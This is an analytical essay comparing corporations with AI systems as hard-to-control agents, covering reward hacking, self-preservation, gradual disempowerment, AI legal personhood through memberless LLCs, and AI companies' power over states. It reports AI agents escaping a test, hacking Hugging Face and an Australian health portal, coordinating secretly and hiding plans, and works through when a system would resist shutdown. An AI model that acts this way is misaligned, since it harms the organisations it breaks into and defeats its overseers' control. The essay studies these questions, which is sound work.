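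Two science fiction writers made similar comparisons in December 2017. Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed News that when technology executives imagined an AI pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences, they were describing how their own companies behaved. Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in Leipzig that corporations were old, slow AIs.

People who use the comparison to warn about companies only have to show that companies can behave like badly designed machines. If those who worry about AI itself want to draw lessons about the control problem, they have to show that what people have learned from controlling companies also applies to machines.

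### Goals that leave something out

Anyone who tells an agent what to do will leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract does not specify whether the seller must still deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or whether the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Owners have the same problem with managers. They want the business run well, but they can only enforce contract terms that a court could check.

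Programmers face this difficulty when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, and it never finished the race.

Companies can treat a regulator's test in much the same way. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised an official emissions test and largely off on the road. As with the boat-racing system, people measured something other than what they wanted, since regulators wanted clean air but measured test results. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating, however, whereas the boat-racing system had only repeated what had scored well before.

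### Ten units of effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that stronger rewards can make this gap more harmful, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply their argument to AI. In an invented example, an agent has ten units of effort to divide between output and safety. The owner can count output but cannot observe safety, so the agent earns one point for each unit of effort it puts into output and nothing for safety. Accidents are expensive if the agent ignores safety altogether, but a few units of effort spent on safety prevent most of them.

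| Effort on output | Effort on safety | Agent's reward | Value of output | Expected cost of accidents | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | £10,000 | £12,000 | −£2,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 points | £8,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 points | £7,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 points | £5,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |

The owner would like the agent to put seven units into output and three into safety, but the agent earns the most by putting all ten into output. This is true whether the agent is a factory manager who wants a bonus or a model whose training reinforces whatever scores best, and it doesn't require any intent to cause accidents. Doubling the reward would not help, because putting all ten units into output would still earn the most.

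Suppose the owner finds a rough way to measure safety and rewards that as well. If the agent earns *a* points for each unit of output and *b* for each unit of safety, and puts *x* units into output, its total reward is

*ax* + *b*(10 − *x*) = 10*b* + (*a* − *b*)*x*.

The agent still puts all its effort into output if the reward for output, *a*, is larger than the reward for safety, *b*, and produces nothing if *b* is larger. It will accept a split of seven and three only when the two rewards are equal, and even then it has no reason to prefer that split to any other. So if an owner can offer only a weak reward for safety because he measures it badly, he has to weaken the reward for output too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car might have to reward speed less than they could, so that their less reliable rewards for considerate driving have some effect.

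For some jobs, the best remedy is to stop rewarding results. A school that pays teachers a fixed salary, whatever their pupils' test scores, gives them less reason to neglect skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. This works because most teachers already care whether children learn. A model that receives the same score whatever it does learns nothing from the score, so this remedy can only help if the model has learned to behave well from other training, such as its initial training on human writing.

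An owner could also sell the business to the agent. A manager who owned the factory would pay for its accidents himself, so he would choose seven and three without anyone having to measure safety. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it everything people value as its goal, which designers do not know how to do. Ownership has limits for human agents too. If the accidents hurt only the neighbours, the new owner will still neglect safety unless a court makes him pay.

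### Survival and secrecy

Companies and AI systems might both come to protect themselves, though for different reasons. Kuipers argues that corporations compete for survival much as living things do, so the ones that last tend to behave as if they wanted to survive and accumulate wealth. He thought a robot might or might not have such a drive, because people design it. Other researchers, beginning with Steve Omohundro in 2008, have argued that a capable AI system would develop this drive while pursuing almost any goal, because it could not achieve the goal if it were switched off, and more money or computing power would usually help.

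Both arguments have exceptions. Film producers often set up a company to make a single film, then wind it up. An AI system would need to understand its own situation and pursue its goal fairly consistently before it had any reason to avoid being turned off. Designers can also try to train AI systems to let people turn them off, whereas nobody can stop unprofitable firms from failing more often than profitable ones. On this point, AI might be easier to control than companies.

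Corporations and AI systems are both hard for outsiders to inspect. Thomas Smythe never returned the Virginia Company's account books, and a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an accountant reads a ledger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They were apparently looking for ways to score well. Investigators had to deal with a secretive company as well as an opaque technology.

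According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms for three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits. It limited them to one week of its AI agents' activity, though the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, and let them into its offices for only a few days. METR used AI models to help analyse the records, and its chief scientist said that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, which were similar to the agents. A company's auditors may also believe what its managers tell them, but auditors are seldom as similar to managers as these models were to the agents.

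### Staff, speed and courts

A company depends on people who can refuse an order or report it. Some OpenAI agents had set up a message board inside the company's systems to coordinate with one another. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) discusses the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that none of them asked a human whether this was all right. If hundreds of employees had secretly planned a burglary on the office network, one of them would probably have told somebody.

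Human staff are less reliable than this suggests. Volkswagen kept its secret for years, and it came out only after researchers from West Virginia University tested some of the cars on the road. Even so, a company has to persuade or frighten each employee who learns a secret into keeping quiet, which gets harder as more employees learn it. Copies of one AI model are likely to share whatever led the first copy to keep quiet, so adding copies may not make a report more likely. For the same reason, adding voters helps less in Condorcet's argument when the voters share errors.

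Companies also change at a human pace. A firm that wants another thousand engineers has to find them, or spend years training them if the skill is rare, whereas anyone with enough computing power can start another thousand copies of a trained model in an afternoon. Parliament could take eighty-five years to dismantle the East India Company's power because the Company changed no faster than Parliament did.

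A company's wealth also depends on the state. A factory belongs to a company only because courts will enforce its claim, so a judge can order the company to sell the factory to pay its debts. An AI system with the right password can use a computer without any legal claim to it. It would still need chips and electricity, whose owners could cut it off if they knew where it was running. Hobbes's sovereign could dissolve a corporation by revoking its charter, but could not stop an unauthorized copy of a model this way because the copy has no charter.

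Courts and customs also fill the gaps in people's instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her way, she walks round it, although the contract does not mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase.

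This description fit AI better in 2018 than it does now. A language model trained on millions of pages by people who dislike breakages can easily predict that the worker will walk round the vase. But knowing a rule is different from following it. The Indian Express reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to keep their plans secret, which suggests they had some idea that people would object.

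### Are companies too weak a model?

Some writers think the comparison fails because companies are not intelligent enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about systems that would greatly exceed humans in virtually every field. He accepted that people can accomplish more in organisations than alone, but he did not think any existing organisation was that capable.

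Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the objection more directly in an article for the website Arbital. He argued that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost a game of Go to the world champion in 2010, because its other employees would hardly have improved the play of its best player. He granted that companies do far better than individuals at work they can divide up, such as designing an airliner.

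A chess match in 1999 supports him. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet with advice from several strong young players. Voting only let them choose among moves that somebody had thought of. They held out for four months, but Kasparov won.

Kuipers partly agreed. He thought that corporations lacked the imagination of gifted individuals such as Steve Jobs, and that no committee could design products as Jobs did. But in 2012 he thought computers lacked this imagination too, and that claim is much less convincing now that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics.

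Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to take much comfort from history. Parliament could regulate the East India Company partly because ministers could understand its business about as well as its directors did. But the comparison still has some use, because if people have had trouble controlling agents no cleverer than themselves, they should expect at least as much trouble with cleverer ones, other things being equal.

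Designers have some advantages over shareholders. They can run an AI system thousands of times in a simulated office before using it in a real one, and retrain it if it behaves badly. No board can do this with a chief executive. However, a system that can tell when it is being tested can behave well then and differently elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

### Or are they not agents at all?

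Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the comparison for the opposite reason. They think it is a mistake to treat a large model as even a weak agent, and that a chatbot is an agent only in the sense that a fictional character such as Peter Rabbit is. They compare large models with markets and bureaucracies only because all of these summarise and reorganise information from people. The price of coffee, for example, reflects the weather in Brazil and the cost of shipping, and a buyer can use it without knowing about either. A large model summarises an enormous amount of writing, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

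This would not make AI harmless. Prices leave out the damage that carbon emissions do, and central banks that reduced the economy to a few figures paid too little attention to housing before the crash of 2008. People built further institutions around earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues want researchers to ask who gains and who loses from AI, and think that talk of superintelligent agents distracts them from this.

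They also conceded that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from becoming an agent, but thought that existing systems were very far from it. That was reasonable in March 2025 for a model that answered questions. It is much less convincing for the agents of 2026, which companies build by giving a model tools and a task and letting it work without supervision. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some invented results, and some tried to hide the evidence, which markets do not do even when they cause great damage.

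People still disagree about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the blog post *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, some see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while security experts see an ordinary failure, in which a company isolated its software badly and left credentials exposed. The sceptics may be right about how the agents got out, but weak security only gave them an opportunity, which they still had to act on.

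Shalizi and Farrell, two of the four authors, have since revised how they describe AI. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (October 2026), they compared it with the Homeric epics, which singers recomposed at each performance from stock characters and situations. An AI model has a far larger stock, including practical knowledge such as how to program a computer, and it can now act out its stories in the world. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) insists that it is still not an individual intelligence in the making.

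They may well be right about where the behaviour comes from. If agents are acting out stories, researchers should find out which stories, and whether different training would give them better ones. But the new description leaves out the part of the old one that mattered most for control. People need to be able to stop a system that can break into a company's computers, whether or not it has a mind. Such a system would probably also count as an agent by List and Pettit's undemanding standard.

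### What if institutions stop needing people?

Many of the safeguards that companies have and AI systems lack come from the companies' human staff. If companies and states replace their staff with AI systems, they will lose those safeguards. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could leave people powerless even if every AI system does what it is told. Runciman similarly fears that states and corporations might join forces with AI and leave people out, but Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail how this could happen.

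Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures mostly produce results that people can live with. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to serve people to some extent because they need people in order to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may well matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

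| | What it needs people for | How this protects them | How AI could end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Firms have to pay wages and make things people want | AI systems do the work, so less income goes to households |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Rulers need a productive population and orders that soldiers will obey | AI profits pay the taxes, and AI systems do the policing and paperwork |
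| Culture | Creating ideas and passing them on | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |

The mechanism is clearest in taxes. Wages and other pay have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, and taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply roughly five-sixths of the federal government's revenue. A government funded this way loses money when its people are ill or badly educated. It would lose much less if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies with a rentier state, which lives on oil or other income that does not depend on most of its citizens. A rentier state can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and has less need to listen to anyone else.

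All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to its rivals if AI systems make the same decisions faster and more cheaply. A state that keeps human officers may fear an enemy that uses AI instead. Parents and employers will also spend less on training people for work they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely.

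Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution may not be able to correct another. If a government tries to pass laws to protect jobs, for example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying against those laws. The government could instead tax the companies and pay everyone an income. People might then live comfortably, but they would rely on money from a state that no longer depended on them.

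In a milder outcome, people might be richer than they are now but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In a worse one, they could not afford land and energy because AI systems can put both to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

### Would people let it happen?

The argument's account of history is too simple. Plantation owners in the American South needed their slaves' work more than almost any employer has needed anyone's, and they used violence to get it. Needing people gives an institution a reason to keep them alive and working, but the institution serves them better only if they can refuse to work, as the South Wales miners did in 1915. This makes the conclusion about AI somewhat stronger, since workers whom an employer can replace have lost the power to refuse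 even if they keep the legal right.

The evidence from rentier states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over a much longer period, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that voters can keep control of a rich state if they have it before the money arrives. But Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so its example does not show what would happen in a state that needed none of them.

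Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI would make rulers as independent of their officials as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Chinese provincial officials have exaggerated economic growth because their superiors judged them by it, and officials could similarly learn to manipulate the data an AI system uses. A government planning a jobs programme also has to choose between helping the unemployed at once and reviving the economy, and no calculation can settle that choice. These are good reasons to expect AI administration to work badly, but even a badly automated government would have fewer officials who could refuse an order.

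In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely adapted. He says that in their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects strong opposition, perhaps long before AI can do everything that people fear. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise act on that belief, whether or not it is true. He calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity.

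Jedlička is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. But they mostly treat resistance as something that economic pressure will overcome, and he is right that history has been less predictable than this. The attack on Hugging Face has already led to some resistance. The Indian Express quotes a member of Congress who hoped it would lead to mandatory reporting of such incidents and who supports a bill to create a way to shut down dangerous models.

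The disagreement is partly about timing. People can resist automation most effectively while employers and governments still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. Resistance could also speed up automation, because repeated strikes give employers another reason to replace workers.

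## Would legal personhood keep AI systems under the state's control?

States control corporations partly by treating them as persons. A corporation owns property and makes promises in its own name, so a court can fine it or enforce its promises. The state that chartered it can also dissolve it. Some lawyers want to control AI systems the same way, while others think personhood would help AI systems escape control.

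Legal personhood means holding legal rights and duties in one's own name. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has used the example of a program that runs a network of vending machines, ordering stock, setting prices and paying people to refill the machines. In law the program is property, so the machines and the takings belong to its owner, and a customer who falls ill after eating a sandwich has to sue the owner. As a legal person, the program could own the machines, sign the contracts and sue a supplier who sent stale bread. The customer could sue the program and collect from whatever it owned.

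Letting customers sue a program could help control it, because a program with money to lose has a reason to be careful. But the program could also use its money to rent computers that its makers cannot reach. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) adds that American companies can hire lawyers, object to unreasonable searches and spend money on political campaigns. A program with these rights could lawfully try to capture the state.

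### A company without people

Bayern argues that a program can get most of these powers without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, known as members, can arrange how it is run by private agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
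2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. She resigns, leaving the LLC with no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and the LLC's own rules require it to follow the program. The program does not have to be intelligent, and one that could restock vending machines would be enough.

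Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, objects to the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also expects courts to reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers that the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members, and that Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. A model statute that Florida and Washington have adapted gives an LLC 90 days without members before it must dissolve, and Bayern thinks the operating agreement can change that period.

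These rules look more like a grace period, perhaps for a company whose owner has died, than permission to operate without people permanently. Scherer's reading is probably better, and LoPucki doubts the fourth step too. But Bayern proposes other ways to reach the same result. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. LoPucki accepts that this would work. Or she can pay 1,000 strangers to become members and require 990 votes for any change. If she pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, so the members can never take control away from the program.

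Bayern also doubts that courts would want to intervene. He imagines an LLC run by a robot buying a house for $350,000 that is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours find out and sue. A judge who cancelled the purchase would have to decide who gets the house and the extra $40,000, though nobody has suffered any harm. This is a good reason to let the sale stand, but the judge could do that and still order a human to take over the company.

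### Choosing the laxest state

A founder can often avoid strict company laws by incorporating elsewhere. LoPucki describes three rules that most of the world follows: a company can incorporate wherever it likes, it can do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it incorporated still governs who may run it. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had incorporated there to avoid Danish rules.

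Governments also earn money from charters. LoPucki reports that company fees and taxes supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004, and he expects governments that compete for this income to regulate companies less and less. If Ohio required every LLC to have a human manager and Delaware did not, the founder could form hers in Delaware and put the vending machines in Ohio. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) agrees that one permissive jurisdiction would probably be enough to make such companies possible, and concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them.

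In 2018 most American states did not ask who owned the companies they chartered, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Stricter rules might not achieve much either. Switzerland requires human beings in the governing bodies of its companies, but a program could pay someone to sign whatever it decided.

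LoPucki thinks such companies would be most successful in crime, because the police cannot arrest a program, and that they would make advanced AI much more dangerous. He assumes without argument that governments will fail to regulate the programs directly. That is plausible for a small program that could hide on almost any computer, but the most capable AI models need large data centres, which are easier to find. LoPucki also acknowledges that a state can seize whatever a company leaves within its borders, so a company that sells sandwiches in Ohio, for example, remains partly under Ohio's control.

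### Do the reasons for corporate personality carry over?

Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person: because it is useful, as with companies, or because the thing deserves it, as with human beings. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI systems persons for either reason, but that none has to and none should at present.

Chesterman's main worry about the first reason is that people would use AI systems to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. If a court awarded her £500,000 and the car owned only itself, worth £20,000, she would lose £480,000 that she might otherwise have recovered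 from the manufacturer. Personhood also isn't necessary for trade, since American law already treats a contract made by a program as its user's contract. He would rather make developers supervise their systems and set money aside for accidents.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a kind of company that AI systems would run and humans would own. The company would own the computing power the systems need for their goals, so a court that fined the company would take away something the systems wanted to keep. The three writers also expect the systems to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that each company would come to act as a single agent and respond sensibly to the threat of being sued.

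This proposal solves the problem of Chesterman's penniless car if the law makes each company keep enough money to pay for the harm it might do. It is less convincing as a way to control an AI system that would not be deterred by losing its company. Hobbes's sovereign could dissolve a corporation and also hang a governor who broke the law, but a company run by AI systems has no human governor to punish. LoPucki points out that a program can copy itself and need not fear capture.

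As for the second reason, Chesterman thinks no AI system has yet given evidence of consciousness. He admits that the law has been inconsistent about who deserves to be a person. Courts in New York refused to treat a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person because he could not bear duties, though infants cannot bear duties either. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians who protect it without giving it any power to act for itself. Guardians could protect an AI system in the same way, but this would give it none of the powers that supporters or critics of AI personhood have in mind.

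### An off-switch for artificial persons

Several prominent critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, oppose rights for AI because they fear that such rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this depends on what kind of person the system is. A state creates corporate persons by registering them and can dissolve them at its discretion, so an AI system that is a person only in this sense already has an off-switch. Human beings are natural persons, whom the state recognises but does not create, and it cannot revoke their fundamental rights. On this view, AI rights conflict with the state's power to shut a system down only if the law recognises some AI systems as natural persons too.

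Alexander and Simon do not think any current AI system qualifies for legal personhood. A future one might need to reason, govern itself, keep a lasting identity and perhaps be conscious. Alexander and Simon would also require it to be firmly inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. A plainly dangerous system would fail this test, so it would still be property and the state could switch it off. The difficult cases would be systems that changed after passing the test or that deceived the examiners.

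For these cases, Alexander and Simon distinguish suspending a system from deleting it. If engineers stop a system but save its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its current state, they can restart it later. Alexander and Simon argue that suspension restricts the system's liberty but not its right to go on existing, and that states already restrict people's liberty for public safety through quarantine and psychiatric detention. They suggest that a trusted AI without personhood could suspend a suspect system at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then hear from an agent the system had named in advance and decide whether to restart it. The board would have to review the case regularly, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

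They also expect a system to resist less if the law guarantees that it will survive. Some invented numbers show when this could work. Suppose a system values carrying on at 100 and deletion at 0. If it resists a shutdown it has an even chance of escaping, and if it fails its makers will delete it, so resisting is worth 50. When shutdown means deletion, complying is worth nothing and the system resists. When shutdown means suspension, and the system values a suspension followed by a restart at 80, it complies if

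80*q* > 50,

where *q* is the chance it gives to a restart. It has to believe that this chance is above 62.5 per cent. But if the system is capable enough to have a 90 per cent chance of escaping, resisting is worth 90, and even a certain restart would not persuade it to comply. The guarantee would therefore work least well on the systems that people most need to stop.

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a man cannot give up the right to resist imprisonment, partly because someone seized by force cannot tell whether his captors mean to kill him. An AI system facing suspension could not be sure it would survive either, however fair the procedure looked, because a later government might stop paying to store it.

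### What happens when a state dissolves a company?

Alexander and Simon are too quick to treat the corporate case as already solved. A state official usually cannot dissolve a company at will. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that a college's charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite without the college's consent. States have since reserved the power to change their company laws, but to dissolve a particular company, an official normally has to prove something like fraud or abuse of the company's powers. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association because its leaders had misused its money. The judge dismissed that part of the case in 2022 but let her pursue less drastic remedies.

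States have rarely forced a large business to dissolve. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. The next year the trust reorganised as a New Jersey corporation and carried on, much as LoPucki would have predicted. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the parent company lost its subsidiaries but kept its charter, and it survives as ExxonMobil.

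Even dissolving the company would not stop the vending machine program. Bayern points out that a dissolved company continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years, and that the program might still be in charge during that time. Whoever is in charge has to sell the company's assets, including the program, to pay its debts, so a buyer could soon have the program running again. Before the dissolution, the program could also have moved the company's money abroad, copied itself to foreign computers or set up another company. If the company was formed in Delaware, Ohio's courts could not dissolve it.

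Dissolving the company would still help the state, because a company that no longer exists cannot send lawyers to keep the police away from its computers, and the program has no rights of its own. Alexander and Simon are therefore right that corporate personhood creates few legal obstacles to switching off an AI system. But the state would have to find the computers and every copy of the program.

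### Who authorised the program?

Hobbes thought a bridge could have an overseer only if its owner or the state appointed one. In Bayern's company, the LLC is like the bridge and the program like the overseer. The founder appointed the program but then left, so no owner can dismiss it. For Hobbes, the program's authority would now have to come from the state's charter alone. But the charters Hobbes described limited a corporation's business, whereas a modern state will register a company for any lawful purpose without asking who or what will run it.

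Hobbes also expected a human being to answer for every unauthorised act with his own property or his life. If the vending machine program hires a burglar to rob a competitor, it has gone beyond any charter, but it has no property or life to lose. A state could close this gap by refusing to register a company unless a human representative accepted liability for whatever its programs did. The representative might only be paid to sign, but if he could lose his house, he would have good reason to insist on a way of stopping the program.

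### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have denied personhood to AI. Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023 passed laws denying it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Alexander and Simon report that several states have enacted or proposed such laws. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would go further than the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. The bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of 2026.

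The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would stop a court from treating an AI system as a natural person, whatever the system turned out to be like. They probably do not affect Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the program does not need to be one. Chesterman's version of a human-only rule has the same weakness, since it would still allow personhood for people's "collective institutions", and an LLC run by a program looks like one from the outside. The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers targets the method more directly. But states generally leave the internal affairs of a Delaware company to Delaware, so Ohio would also have to require human management of any company doing business there. That could shut down the vending machines in Ohio, though the program could go on running machines in other states.

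## Could AI companies become too strong for the state?

The companies that build the most capable AI models are harder for a state to control because governments buy their products and want their investment. Chesterman argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. He points out that publicly funded universities did much of the early work on machine learning, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked.

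A company can lead in a technology and still have to obey its government. Hobbes would have asked whether AI companies could raise an army, win subjects away from their sovereign or empty his treasury. The East India Company gave gifts to ministers, so it also matters whether AI companies could buy the sovereign's decisions.

### Force without an army

No AI company has soldiers, but some have models that could do serious damage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety framework. A model reaches this level, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

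A company that turned such a model on its own government would probably gain little. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A similar attack could disrupt a state without giving the company any means to occupy ministries or collect taxes, and the police could be in the company's offices the same day.

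Companies are more likely to gain military influence by selling to armies. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 but changed course within a year. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If an army relies on a company's AI, the company may have views on how the army should use it.

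### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and refused to let a private supplier decide which operations were acceptable.

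The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. Days later, on 27 February, he instead declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

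Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked. But she thought officials could hardly have believed Anthropic would sabotage its own product when they had just proposed forcing the company to supply them.

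Anthropic lost the second case, which concerned a different statute. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions. It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered necessary.

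Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would agree to one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

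The majority's worry resembles Hobbes's fear of divided obedience, applied to a machine. An officer gives Claude an order, but Anthropic has already trained it to refuse some orders. Hobbes would have sided with the Pentagon, since he thought that only the sovereign could judge what defence requires. However, Lin found that Anthropic could not access the models running on national security systems, so it could not countermand an order during a war. Anthropic had refused in advance to sell certain services, which is very different from commanding a rival force. Tocqueville might have seen the company as an association protecting everyone's liberty by defending its own rights.

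The dispute also shows how much each side needed the other. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran a month after Hegseth had banned it. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the ban. A state with several suppliers can risk a dispute with one, even if replacing it takes months.

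### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

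| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
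| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at an Australian government health portal while reviewing billions of test and training runs, which explains some of the delay. It then waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about the company's slowness, but his officials took another nine days to tell his office.

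Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. No Australian stopped obeying the government, so the hack did not divide obedience in Hobbes's sense. OpenAI had not told the agent to break in. The company apologised and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney to answer a parliamentary committee's questions.

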